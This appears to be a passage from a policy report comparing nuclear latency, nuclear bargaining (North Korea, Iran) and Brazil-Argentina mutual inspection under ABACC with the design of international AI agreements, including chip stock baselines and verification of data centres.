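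Fuhrmann's before-and-after comparison removes differences that stay constant over time, such as geography. It can't fully remove the effect of changes that coincide with the plant's opening, such as a new alliance that the data don't capture. The effect of restraint is even harder to isolate, because a government whose relations with a rival are improving has less reason to race for a bomb, while one that expects war has more. Better relations might therefore cause restraint rather than result from it, which could account for much of the gap between his two groups.

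The number of countries is also small. In a note on the book, Lodgaard reports that 13 countries got no further than making laboratory quantities of bomb material and 10 reached full latency, meaning they could make enough for at least one bomb. Another 10 went on to build nuclear weapons. With so few latent states, a handful of unusual cases could affect the results a great deal, even though the data include thousands of yearly observations of rival pairs.

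Fuhrmann treats the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies. He coded what each latent state was doing, but deterrence depends on what its rivals believed, and even officials in the same government can disagree. Before the 2025 attack, for example, Iran did not appear to meet his definition of an unrestrained programme, because there was no good evidence that it had decided to build a bomb, but many Israeli and American officials believed that it was determined to build one. If an attack on a restrained state counts as proof that its rivals didn't recognise its restraint, almost no attack could count against the theory.

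On this evidence, some latent states probably gain influence, especially over allies, and may face fewer crises. Fuhrmann's theory predicts that these benefits will often be small and that states will not get them consistently. None of these studies shows that an unbuilt weapon is a dependable substitute for a built one.

### The conditions for recessed deterrence

To deter an attack with an unbuilt weapon, a state has to be able to finish the weapon before it loses the war. Iraq began a crash programme after invading Kuwait in August 1990 and hoped to have a bomb by April 1991, but the American-led coalition had driven it out of Kuwait by the end of February. The coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might already have a bomb, but attacked anyway. Fuhrmann thinks latency helps against an invasion meant to overthrow a government quickly only if the state is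 within days of a bomb. Few states can get that close without a large plant already running. Of 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuges, seven succeeded, and they took ten years on average to reach a first demonstration plant.

The means of building the weapon also have to survive an attack. A state can spread out its plants, bury them or move equipment between sites, and its engineers keep their knowledge even if the buildings are lost. Fuhrmann wrote in April 2025 that Iran might find it easier than it seemed to convince attackers that its programme would survive. Much of Iran's enriched uranium probably survived the bombing that began two months later, but the prospect of its survival had not prevented the attack. Material that would survive an attack is a deterrent only if the attacker expects the state to be able to use it afterwards.

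For latent capability to deter, rivals need to know what the state can do and what would make it move closer to a weapon. Secret plants can't deter rivals who don't know about them, and Gsponer and Hurni call visibility and transparency essential to proving a latent capability. But visibility also shows an attacker where to aim, and rivals interpret what they see according to who owns it. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* observes that Germany's part in the enrichment company Urenco worries hardly anyone, while Iran's programme worries many governments. Yet Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan especially well placed to use latent deterrence. All three also have American protection, so it would be hard to tell whether latency or that protection was deterring an attacker.

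A party to an AI agreement might try something similar by keeping idle chips and a partly trained model, and threatening to finish the model if another party cheated. This threat would probably not meet these conditions today. It might be fast enough, since a large cluster could finish the training in about a month, but a rival with more chips or a better model could finish first and interfere. Copies of the model would be easy to hide, but the chips would be in conspicuous buildings that Plan A deliberately leaves exposed to the other side. The most serious problem is that there is no known threshold. Governments know roughly what a bomb made from 25 kg of uranium-235 would do, but nobody can say how much more training would make a particular model dangerous, or whether its owner could control it well enough to use it in retaliation. Rivals might therefore dismiss the threat, or fear that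 the model was nearly finished and attack the data centres.

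## Building capability before negotiating it away

A state that is able to build a bomb can also threaten to move closer to building one and offer to stop if another government makes concessions. In 1975 the CIA reviewed several allies that had tried this with the United States. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea wanted military help or firmer defence commitments, and Japan wanted the return of Okinawa, which the United States had held since 1945. The agency expected such cases to become more common, as Tristan Volpe recounts in *Threatening Proliferation* (2018).

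### The threat and the promise

In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), Volpe argues that this kind of bargaining requires a believable threat and a believable promise, and that strengthening the threat weakens the promise. The other government has to expect the state to move towards a bomb if its demands are refused and to stop if they are met. A state that can't yet make fissile material has a weak threat, and others can easily block it by cancelling a sale. A state weeks from a bomb has a strong threat, but its promise is hard to believe because it could break it before anyone reacted.

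Suppose the other government would pay 100 to prevent a bomb that was otherwise certain. A beginner has a 10 percent chance of building one and a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise to stop, so its promise is worth 9. For a state with moderate capability, the chances are 50 and 70 percent, so the promise is worth 35. For an advanced state, they are 90 and 20 percent, so the promise is worth 18. These numbers are invented, but they show why the price of a promise could peak at moderate capability.

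In Volpe's dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), the middle range begins when a state can first run an enrichment or reprocessing plant and ends when it can produce one bomb's worth of material at short notice. Beyond that point, a state can still make its promise not to build a bomb believable by giving up machines and material, leaving its plants where others could bomb them, or finding a third country that would punish it for cheating. But these steps involve greater sacrifices as the programme grows, and by then scientists, officers and politicians have a stake in keeping it.

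The dissertation sorts eleven episodes by the strength of the threat and the promise.

| | Strong promise | Weak promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate threat** | Agreement: Italy (1960s), West Germany (1969), Japan (1972), North Korea (1994), Libya (2003) | Stalemate: Japan (1964), North Korea (1993), Iran (2005) |
| **Severe threat** | Agreement at a high price: Iran (2013) | Sanctions: North Korea (2006), Iran (2009) |

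Japan is the most successful case. It tried a nuclear threat in 1957, when it had little nuclear technology, and failed. In the late 1960s, with a reactor running and a reprocessing plant planned, it quietly linked its nuclear future to the return of Okinawa. The United States returned the islands in 1972, and Japan then expanded its civilian programme. Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) studies Japan alongside West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

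In the table, every strong promise brought an agreement and no weak one did, whatever the level of capability. This pattern is weaker evidence than it would be if Volpe had measured the promises independently of the results. He judges a promise largely by whether the other government believed it at the time, and a government that signs an agreement has usually decided that the promise is good enough. The table therefore shows that believable promises matter, but it is weaker evidence that states can best make them in the middle range of capability.

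### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

North Korea started a 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon in 1986 and had nearly finished a large reprocessing plant beside it by 1991. It was also building two much bigger reactors. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single run. Inspectors' samples pointed to several runs, so it might have hidden enough plutonium for a bomb.

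North Korea had just lost its Soviet subsidies and badly needed fuel. In March 1993 it gave 90 days' notice that it would leave the NPT, which led the United States to negotiate. North Korean negotiators asked for energy aid, an end to American threats, and modern light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs. The Americans wanted a firm commitment first, and the talks stalled for a year.

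In May 1994 North Korea began removing spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without inspectors present. It worked twice as fast as the inspectors had expected and destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium it had already made. President Clinton considered bombing the site. His commander in Korea, General Gary Luck, said the United States could win a war, but that it would cause a million casualties and a trillion dollars in damage. Former president Jimmy Carter then visited Pyongyang, and the two sides returned to talks.

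Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plants, seal the reprocessing line, stop work on the bigger reactors and stay in the NPT. In return, the United States promised about $50 million worth of heavy fuel oil a year, light-water reactors worth $4 billion, better trade and political relations, and a formal assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea. The United States spread these benefits over years so that it could withhold the rest if North Korea cheated.

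The 1994 Agreed Framework let North Korea keep much of its nuclear capability. North Korea didn't have to dismantle the Yongbyon plants until the end of the process, and the spent fuel stayed in the country in the meantime. The agreement did not cover missiles or bomb design, and it postponed the question of hidden plutonium. It collapsed when the United States confronted North Korea over a secret enrichment programme in 2002. North Korea then extracted plutonium from the stored fuel and tested a bomb in 2006, while the light-water reactors it had been promised were still unfinished.

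The United States got eight years without plutonium production at Yongbyon, and the two bigger reactors never ran. It is less certain that the case supports Volpe's middle range, because if North Korea had already hidden a bomb's worth of plutonium, it was past the range's upper boundary when it signed.

### What Iran's growth bought

Iran negotiated with Britain, France and Germany between 2003 and 2005. It wanted to keep enriching uranium, and offered a permanent inspector at Natanz and a written promise never to leave the NPT. The Europeans refused because neither would have reduced Iran's capability. During the talks, Iran finished a plant for converting uranium, and the number of centrifuges at Natanz rose from about 150 to more than 1,000.

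| Date | What Iran had | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2005 | Over 1,000 centrifuges | Europeans: no enrichment. Iran: enrichment under closer inspection | No deal |
| October 2009 | 1,500 kg of low-enriched uranium | Send 1,200 kg abroad in exchange for reactor fuel | Iran accepted, then backed out |
| May 2010 | 2,300 kg | The same 1,200 kg | Iran accepted, the United States refused |
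| 2013 | About 19,500 centrifuges and 9,700 kg | Temporary limits for some sanctions relief | Interim deal in November |

The fuel swap shows how a growing stockpile can ruin an offer. In 2009 the swap would have left Iran with about 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, far too little for a bomb. Seven months later, the same shipment would have left about 1,100 kg, which American officials considered enough for one after further enrichment. They also doubted that Iran would keep its word, because its supreme leader had apparently vetoed the first deal after his negotiators accepted it. The UN Security Council imposed new sanctions in June 2010, and a European oil embargo followed in 2012.

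This looks like the kind of failure Volpe predicts for a state that has built too much. But in the 2015 deal, Iran obtained broad sanctions relief and acceptance of its enrichment programme, which the Europeans had refused to accept ten years earlier. Even under the deal's limit, Iran could run 5,060 centrifuges, about five times as many as it had in 2005.

Building more centrifuges seems to have helped Iran win its main demand, the right to enrich. Volpe, who finished his dissertation before the final deal, says a state with a program as advanced as Iran's sacrifices a lot for modest rewards. Iran certainly sacrificed a lot, but the right to enrich was not a modest reward. Sanctions and the election of a more conciliatory president in 2013 also helped produce the deal.

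Iran's second build-up went much worse. In talks that began in April 2021, it wanted the United States to lift sanctions and guarantee that it would not abandon the deal again. Iran got neither, though it was enriching uranium to 60 percent by then. Its threat to build a bomb was easy to believe. In 2024 a former head of its atomic energy organisation compared its position to "having all the parts to build a car", according to War on the Rocks. But people had less reason to trust its promise not to build one, and the old limits would no longer have kept its breakout time at a full year.

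*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, places Iran beyond Volpe's middle range in these years. It finds that the programme probably brought some benefits until about April 2024, by discouraging both harsher American retaliation for attacks by Iran's allies and stronger pressure at the IAEA. As Iran's other defences weakened, its leaders increasingly treated the programme as something they had to protect, and UN sanctions and two wars followed.

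In the Carnegie podcast *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes*, Bateman and Acton (2026) discuss the view that Iran came out of the second war with more leverage because its uranium had survived. By December 2026, Iran had not turned that leverage into a nuclear agreement.

Volpe's theory focuses on whether the state with the nuclear programme can make credible promises, but the United States had trouble making them too. After 2018, Iran had good reason to doubt that any US president could bind the next one. That doubt could have stopped a deal even if Iran had stayed well inside the middle range.

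### If the state wanted the capability anyway

A simpler explanation is that these states wanted the means to build a bomb and bargained only to gain time. Volpe partly agrees. He accepts that countries rarely build such expensive plants just to trade them away, and he thinks North Korea was both protecting its programme and collecting aid its rulers needed. Iran's negotiators in 2003 were mainly trying to prevent an attack and keep their plants.

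North Korea's later behaviour favours the simpler explanation. In 2007 the United States and other governments offered it rewards at each stage of disabling Yongbyon, but North Korea stopped after the first steps. One former American official told Volpe that it had decided "the juice was not worth the squeeze". Libya fits the bargaining explanation better, because in 2003 it gave up its whole enrichment programme for sanctions relief. But Libya had already dismantled and boxed its centrifuges, so it had less to lose.

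A state can have both motives at once. North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 accepted limits on their programmes in return for concessions, while keeping the ability to start again. A government negotiating with such a state can still secure a useful delay, but it should expect to concede far more for dismantlement, if the state will agree to that at all.

### How rewards for stopping encourage others to start

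Paul Wolfowitz, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate in 1995 that appearing to yield to North Korea would bring more pressure later. Victor Gilinsky, a former US nuclear regulator, objected in 1997 that North Korea could go on threatening to restart the plants it had kept.

North Korea soon tried the same method with missiles. It may have learned their value from Israel, which in 1993 was ready to offer North Korea about $1 billion in aid to stop selling missiles to the Middle East. The United States persuaded Israel to shelve the deal. After testing a long-range rocket in August 1998, North Korea asked the United States for $500 million a year to end missile exports, and raised the price to $1 billion the following March. The Americans refused to pay cash.

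North Korea did better with a large tunnel at Kumchangri, which the United States suspected of being the site of a secret reactor. It agreed to an inspection in return for food aid, and in May 1999 the inspectors found nothing nuclear there. Another government could conclude from this that digging a suspicious tunnel can be enough to win concessions, even if there is nothing nuclear inside.

The evidence that other countries learned this lesson is weaker. Saudi Arabia promised in 2015 to match Iran's enrichment while seeking a formal defence treaty with the United States, but it may have been reacting to Iran's capability rather than to the rewards Iran received. Countries considering the same approach could also see its risks. South Korea had to cancel its reprocessing plant in 1976, North Korea came close to war in 1994, and Iran faced years of sanctions before its deal.

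Refusing ever to reward states for limiting their capability would remove the incentive to build it up first, but it would also have ruled out North Korea's 1994 freeze and the 2015 limits on Iran. Volpe recommends combining rewards with punishments, and offering rewards only if the deal prevents further growth. It would help even more to settle how much existing capability counts before anyone has a reason to add to it. The 1968 NPT did this for nuclear-weapon-state status by setting a 1967 cut-off, so the treaty did not reward India with that status for its 1974 test, though the rule didn't stop India from building weapons.

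### Chip stocks before an AI agreement

An AI agreement could reward a build-up even if nobody made a threat. Suppose country A has 8 million H100-equivalents and country B has 2 million, and they are negotiating a treaty that would let each keep half its chips. If B doubles its stock before the signing date, it keeps 2 million instead of 1 million. At the rate used earlier for a well-run cluster, B could then complete a forbidden training run of 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks instead of 29 days.

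A would probably respond by building too. If both countries double their stocks before the treaty halves them, A ends up with 8 million chips and B with 2 million, the same as they had at the start.

The table shows how many chips A and B keep, in millions, under this rule and two alternatives.

| Rule | Nobody builds | Only B doubles | Both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the stock on the signing date | A 4, B 1 | A 4, B 2 | A 8, B 2 |
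| Half the stock on an earlier date | A 4, B 1 | A 4, B 1 | A 4, B 1 |
| Common ceiling of 1 million | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 |

Deeper cuts weaken the incentive to buy chips before the treaty under the first rule. If each country keeps half its stock, B has to buy two chips to keep one, and if each keeps a tenth, B has to buy ten. But B can also use the chips to earn money and train models before the treaty takes effect, so it might buy them anyway.

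A retroactive baseline removes the reward for building up before negotiations only if its date falls before governments expected the baseline to matter. It also requires a reliable count of past stocks. Inspectors can count the chips in a building today, but for an earlier year they would depend on sales and delivery records. A baseline drawn from legal sales would leave out chips smuggled into China, and China would have to admit to the smuggling to have them counted.

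A common ceiling doesn't need past records, but in this example A would have to give up seven-eighths of its chips and B only half. A probably wouldn't accept that without something in return. Countries below the ceiling might also treat it as a target, and an alliance could gain by having each member build up to its own limit.

A country that stockpiled chips before signing MIRI's draft treaty would not raise the treaty's limit on training runs, but it would have a shorter breakout time if it later broke the agreement.

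None of these rules removes the advantage of having more chips if the talks fail. If B has doubled its stock, it can walk away with 4 million chips, and A knows this during the negotiations. B might use that position to demand a later baseline date or a higher ceiling. Iran's negotiators used similar leverage when their programme had grown so much that it was unrealistic to demand they give up enrichment entirely.

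Some writers already advise governments to gain a strong position early. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, urges countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to build data centres, invest in leading AI companies and use their role in the chip supply chain to secure access to American AI. It warns that the longer these countries wait, the less leverage they will have. It doesn't recommend developing their own frontier models, because they would struggle to catch up.

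Allies would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, which differs from threatening to build something dangerous and then stopping. Forethought also suggests that allies demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so they could retaliate if the United States cut off their access. This resembles Volpe's idea of making a promise believable by leaving valuable plants exposed.

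The AI Futures Project considers a scenario closer to the nuclear pattern, in which China tries to divert chips in the year before a deal. But that is a modelling assumption, and Forethought's plan is advice. There is little evidence that any government is already buying chips to improve its terms in a future AI agreement. Such a motive would also be hard to detect, since governments and companies have ordinary commercial and military reasons to buy the same chips.

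## Brazil and Argentina: two rivals that inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil developed their nuclear capability outside the NPT. Both kept their enrichment plants, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) has organised these inspections ever since. This arrangement is the closest nuclear precedent for proposals that the United States and China audit each other's data centres.

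### Two unequal programmes

Argentina was ahead in the early 1980s. It had two power reactors running by 1983, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Argentina*. In November of that year, its military government announced it had enriched uranium at a secret plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter uranium-235 crosses slightly more easily. World Nuclear News' *Argentina inaugurates enrichment plant* (2015) gives its original capacity as 20,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. At that capacity, the plant could in theory produce a significant quantity from natural uranium in about three months.

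The plant probably fell far short of this. Diffusion uses a lot of electricity, and a diplomat at Brazil's embassy in Buenos Aires studied the local power supply and concluded that it couldn't run enough compressors to enrich uranium on a significant scale. A former Brazilian official recalled this analysis at a 2012 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, where historians questioned retired negotiators about newly released documents. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) contains the transcript.

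Brazil had more industry than Argentina but less nuclear technology. From 1979 its army, navy and air force each ran their own laboratories in a "parallel" programme, partly secret and closed to international inspectors. Brazil bought centrifuge parts and designs in Europe and small amounts of highly enriched uranium from China. It paid for much of the work by trading uranium concentrate for Iraqi oil. In 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the air force had drilled shafts for nuclear tests at Cachimbo, in the Amazon region. Brazil told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste. In September 1987 Brazil announced that it could enrich uranium, nearly four years after Argentina did.

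A US intelligence estimate of September 1982, described in Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015), warned that if either Brazil or Argentina built a nuclear device, the other might hurry to follow. The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) reported that some officers in Brazil and Chile had reacted to Pilcaniyeu by urging their governments to step up nuclear work.

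### From a dam to a treaty

The worst quarrel between the two countries in the 1970s was over the giant Itaipu dam, which Brazil was building with Paraguay on the Paraná River, a few kilometres upstream of Argentina. Brazil and Argentina settled the dispute in 1979. In May 1980 General João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina since 1935, and he and General Jorge Videla signed an agreement to cooperate on nuclear technology. Both military governments resented American efforts to restrict nuclear exports.

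Before Argentina announced its success at Pilcaniyeu, President Reynaldo Bignone told Brazil about it in a personal letter. President Figueiredo replied the same day that he was delighted and knew Argentina's intentions were peaceful (*Letter, Brazilian President Figueiredo to Argentinian President Bignone*, 1983).

The two countries took much longer to agree on inspections. Paul Findley, an American congressman, suggested in 1977 that they inspect each other. The Argentines were interested, but Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the idea at once. Raúl Alfonsín, Argentina's elected president since December 1983, proposed mutual inspections again in 1985, but Brazil agreed only to a joint working group. That October, Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice changed course to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

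The presidents then started visiting each other's most sensitive sites. Alfonsín showed Pilcaniyeu to Brazil's president, José Sarney, in July 1987. Two months later Sarney sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín about Brazil's enrichment success before the public heard of it. Alfonsín toured the Brazilian navy's enrichment site at Aramar in April 1988, and Sarney saw Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza that November.

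Ricupero thought Brazil's success made an agreement easier. Brazil's nuclear officials had been very hard to persuade while Argentina was ahead, but afterwards "it was as if we had tied the game", and both sides could accept a freeze.

In November 1990 the next two presidents, Fernando Collor and Carlos Menem, committed their countries to a common nuclear policy. On 18 July 1991, in Guadalajara, Mexico, they signed the agreement that created ABACC. The agreement limits both countries to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and bans nuclear explosions, even those described as peaceful. In December 1991 the two governments and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so the two were inspecting each other for several years before either was a member.

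### How an inspection works

Both countries account for their nuclear material under the same rules, called the Common System of Accounting and Control. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 10,000 kg of uranium, receives 4,000 kg and ships 3,900 kg. It should then hold 10,100 kg. If inspectors find 10,080 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing 20 kg. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material.

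Brazilian and Argentine inspectors check each other's nuclear plants. They work in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions. ABACC says their knowledge of the technology makes inspections more effective. Each country appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission and supplies six of ABACC's twelve technical staff. The countries swap the top two posts every year.

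In 2025 ABACC had 75 facilities under its safeguards, and its 98 inspectors carried out 119 inspections. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) breaks down the previous year's work by country.

| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Checks of a plant's full inventory | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

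Brazil had half as many facilities as Argentina but took up two and a half times as many inspector-days. This was partly because inspectors had to be at the Angra 2 power station almost continuously from April to September while it moved spent fuel into dry storage. ABACC found no sign that either country had broken the agreement.

The IAEA inspects the same plants as ABACC, usually at the same time. The two agencies share cameras, measuring equipment and auditing software to avoid duplicating work, but each draws its own conclusions. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024. It also developed a way to sample uranium gas by absorbing it in alumina pellets, which inspectors used routinely for the first time that year. In December 2025, ABACC trained six of its own inspectors alongside six from the IAEA, partly at Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende.

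### Whether inspection ended the rivalry

Mutual inspection probably did not end the nuclear rivalry between Argentina and Brazil, because it began after the two countries were already cooperating. They settled their dispute over the dam in 1979 and began nuclear cooperation in 1980, but ABACC's first inspectors did not start work until 1992. Democracy can't explain the start of cooperation either, because generals ruled both countries in 1980. It probably helped later, since Alfonsín and Sarney used the nuclear talks to strengthen civilian control over their armed forces.

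Scholars also disagree about how far Brazil and Argentina were nuclear rivals. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) divides them into two schools. One, represented by João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan, holds that each country wanted nuclear technology as insurance against the other, until Argentina became too weak to compete. The other holds that the two never feared each other enough to race, and that resisting American pressure united them. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) supports the second school, concluding that their political rivalry never became a nuclear one.

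The evidence for this conclusion comes partly from retired diplomats, who had reasons to remember the process as smooth. Mallea and colleagues acknowledge this and say they challenged the diplomats' accounts with documents from the time. Some people in Brazil did want a bomb. The army minister publicly supported building one in 1985, and in 1990 Brazil's science minister revealed that the armed forces had given Collor a 50-page plan for a weapons programme. But Argentina's government chose not to make an issue of the Cachimbo shafts, which suggests that it was not very afraid of Brazil. Both programmes were also small. Mallea and colleagues leave open whether the two governments would have stayed so calm if either had been enriching uranium on an industrial scale.

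Inspection has probably done more to preserve the settlement than to create it. After 2003 Brazil revived its nuclear programme, and its vice-president spoke of the value of a nuclear deterrent. Argentine officials worried, but their inspectors were already visiting Brazil's plants. According to Spektor, some Argentines see ABACC as Argentina's only way to "peep into" the Brazilian programme. The presidential visits are better evidence that openness can help before a settlement is complete, because they took place while both enrichment programmes were still outside safeguards.

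### What Brazil has kept from inspectors

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an industrial enrichment plant at Resende and refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges, saying it had to protect them from industrial espionage. Late that year the two sides agreed that inspectors could examine the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, but Brazil could keep the centrifuges themselves behind panels.

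Inspectors can still do most of the important checks at such a plant, including weighing the uranium going in and out, measuring how enriched it is and taking swabs for traces of highly enriched uranium. But without seeing the centrifuges, they find it harder to judge each one's enrichment capacity, and so how quickly Brazil could break out.

Neither country appears to have adopted the Additional Protocol. Costa found that both had rejected it up to 2008, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, in a country profile covering 2023, urges Argentina to conclude one. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out new non-proliferation commitments until the nuclear powers disarm. In Argentina, opponents argue that the protocol would make ABACC redundant. In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted the four-party agreement as a provisional substitute for the protocol when countries want to buy enrichment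 or reprocessing technology. The agreement is a weaker substitute because ABACC is much better placed to check declared plants than to find hidden ones.

Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine would be harder to inspect because its fuel could spend years inside a naval reactor, where regular inspections would reveal military secrets. The four-party agreement allows special procedures for such fuel, and Brazil opened talks with the IAEA about them in 2022. Inspectors might measure the fuel before it goes into the submarine and after it comes out, but in between they would have to rely on seals and on the submarine's return to port. Brazil plans to use low-enriched uranium, so anyone who diverted the fuel would have to enrich it further to make a bomb.

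### Mutual audits of data centres

Counting AI chips would be much like counting fuel rods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Inspectors could start doing this immediately. Plan A's audited data centres, which *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) calls "whitesites", would also depend on tracking chips.

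Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. When Plan A allows a data centre to run existing models but not train new ones, operators would remove the fast connections that let many racks of chips train a model together. Auditors would also record the data entering and leaving each rack, and recompute a random sample of the outputs to check that they came from an approved model. If auditors recompute one output in every 1,000, an operator who includes 5,000 false ones has less than a 1 percent chance of escaping detection.

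But the computer that does the checking would handle the other side's secrets. If its operators could smuggle out only 1,000 bits a second, copying a model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, would take about 250 years, but a 100-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 13 minutes. This leak would matter less under Plan A, because developers would already be sharing their research, but users' private data and military work would still be at risk.

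*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes putting single-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre and building a separate data centre that both governments have verified. The shared centre could examine secret records and report only whether they comply with the agreement. The team judges that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computations today, but that five years of serious work would make it possible. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* estimates that Plan A's technology would take one to two years to develop.

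| What auditors check | What else they could learn | Nearest ABACC practice |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | How much compute a country has, and where to attack it | Counting material, seals and cameras |
| Power supply and connections | How fast it could start a large training run | Visits to check a plant's design |
| A sample of the data sent between racks | Users' data, training methods and military work | Sampling uranium |
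| A yes-or-no answer from a shared data centre | Very little, if the hardware is sound | None |

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this kind of exposure helps explain why arms control is so rare. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarises their argument that the same access can reassure one government and show it weaknesses in the other that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building, as they would in most large data centres. Daley adds that better AI would let governments extract more secrets from the same monitoring records, including those collected years earlier. A government that fears this will provide less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access.

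Learning where the data centres are would matter little under Plan A, because the plan deliberately leaves each side's new ones exposed to the other. Inspections could still reveal sensitive information about what the computers are working on. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling such a system "trustless", because each government would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying.

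Argentina and Brazil had an easier task than the United States and China would have with AI. Neither was preparing to attack the other, and their inspectors could measure uranium without learning how a centrifuge worked, though Brazil still insisted on hiding its centrifuges. ABACC's way of recruiting inspectors would be even harder to copy, because it would mean sending engineers from Chinese AI companies into American data centres, and Americans into Chinese ones. These engineers would understand what they saw, but they would also be the people best able to use it.

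Daley wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test monitoring methods together before negotiators commit to a position. They would measure what each method detects and what information it leaks. Similar joint work for the nuclear test-ban treaty took two decades, which he considers far too long for AI. The presidents of Brazil and Argentina began with something simpler, touring each other's enrichment plants several years before their governments agreed to regular inspections.

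## Shared enrichment plants and fuel banks

Argentina and Brazil each kept a national enrichment plant and let the other inspect it. Governments have also tried to make national plants unnecessary, either by sharing ownership of a plant or by guaranteeing fuel to countries that don't build their own. Both approaches would give a country reactor fuel without the means to make bomb material. The idea dates from soon after the first atomic bombs, but most countries that wanted their own plants have rejected it.

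### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company, led the consultants who wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was one of the consultants.

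The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If countries could run reactors that made plutonium, and only good faith and inspectors kept them from using it in bombs, rivalry would push them to cheat. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Countries and companies could still run research reactors, and power reactors whose fuel the Authority had "denatured" by mixing in other isotopes. Cheating would then be much easier to recognise, because any national enrichment plant would be illegal, whatever its purpose.

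The Authority couldn't have defended its plants against a host country's army. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. They estimated that the country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal later also chose a year, but as the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb rather than to build an arsenal.

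Under this plan, countries with plants would have needed roughly the same time to build weapons. A country that seized its plant would have had a head start only for as long as the others took to notice and respond, and a seizure is hard to miss. Countries without a plant would not have had this protection.

The consultants wrongly assumed that denatured plutonium would be unusable in bombs without a major effort to purify it; the United States later concluded that even reactor-grade plutonium works. The consultants did expect the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and wanted the Authority to do its own research so that it would be the first to know when it did.

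Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. The American plan would have required the Soviets to accept international control while the United States still had a monopoly, and the negotiations failed.

### Four ways to share

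Interest in shared enrichment plants and fuel banks revived after the exposure of A.Q. Khan's smuggling network. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, traces the debate to a fear that more countries would acquire enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei asked a group of experts to review the options, and they reported in the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005).

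The experts used two main criteria. An arrangement should reduce the risk of proliferation, which includes theft, leaks of technology, secret parallel programmes and a breakout by the host country. It should also assure members of their supply. The experts also considered where the plant stands, who has access to the technology, how deeply members take part, what special safeguards apply, and whether members get other inducements such as trade or security guarantees.

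The two main criteria often conflict. A member that knows how to build centrifuges is less vulnerable to a fuel cut-off, but it can also build its own enrichment plant.

| | Owners | Operator | Who knows the technology | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | British and Dutch governments, German power companies | Urenco | The three partner countries | All three, plus the United States |
| Eurodif | France, with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran | France | France | France |
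| Angarsk centre | Russia, with Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine | Russia | Russia | Siberia |
| IAEA fuel bank | IAEA | A Kazakh fuel company | No enrichment takes place | Kazakhstan |

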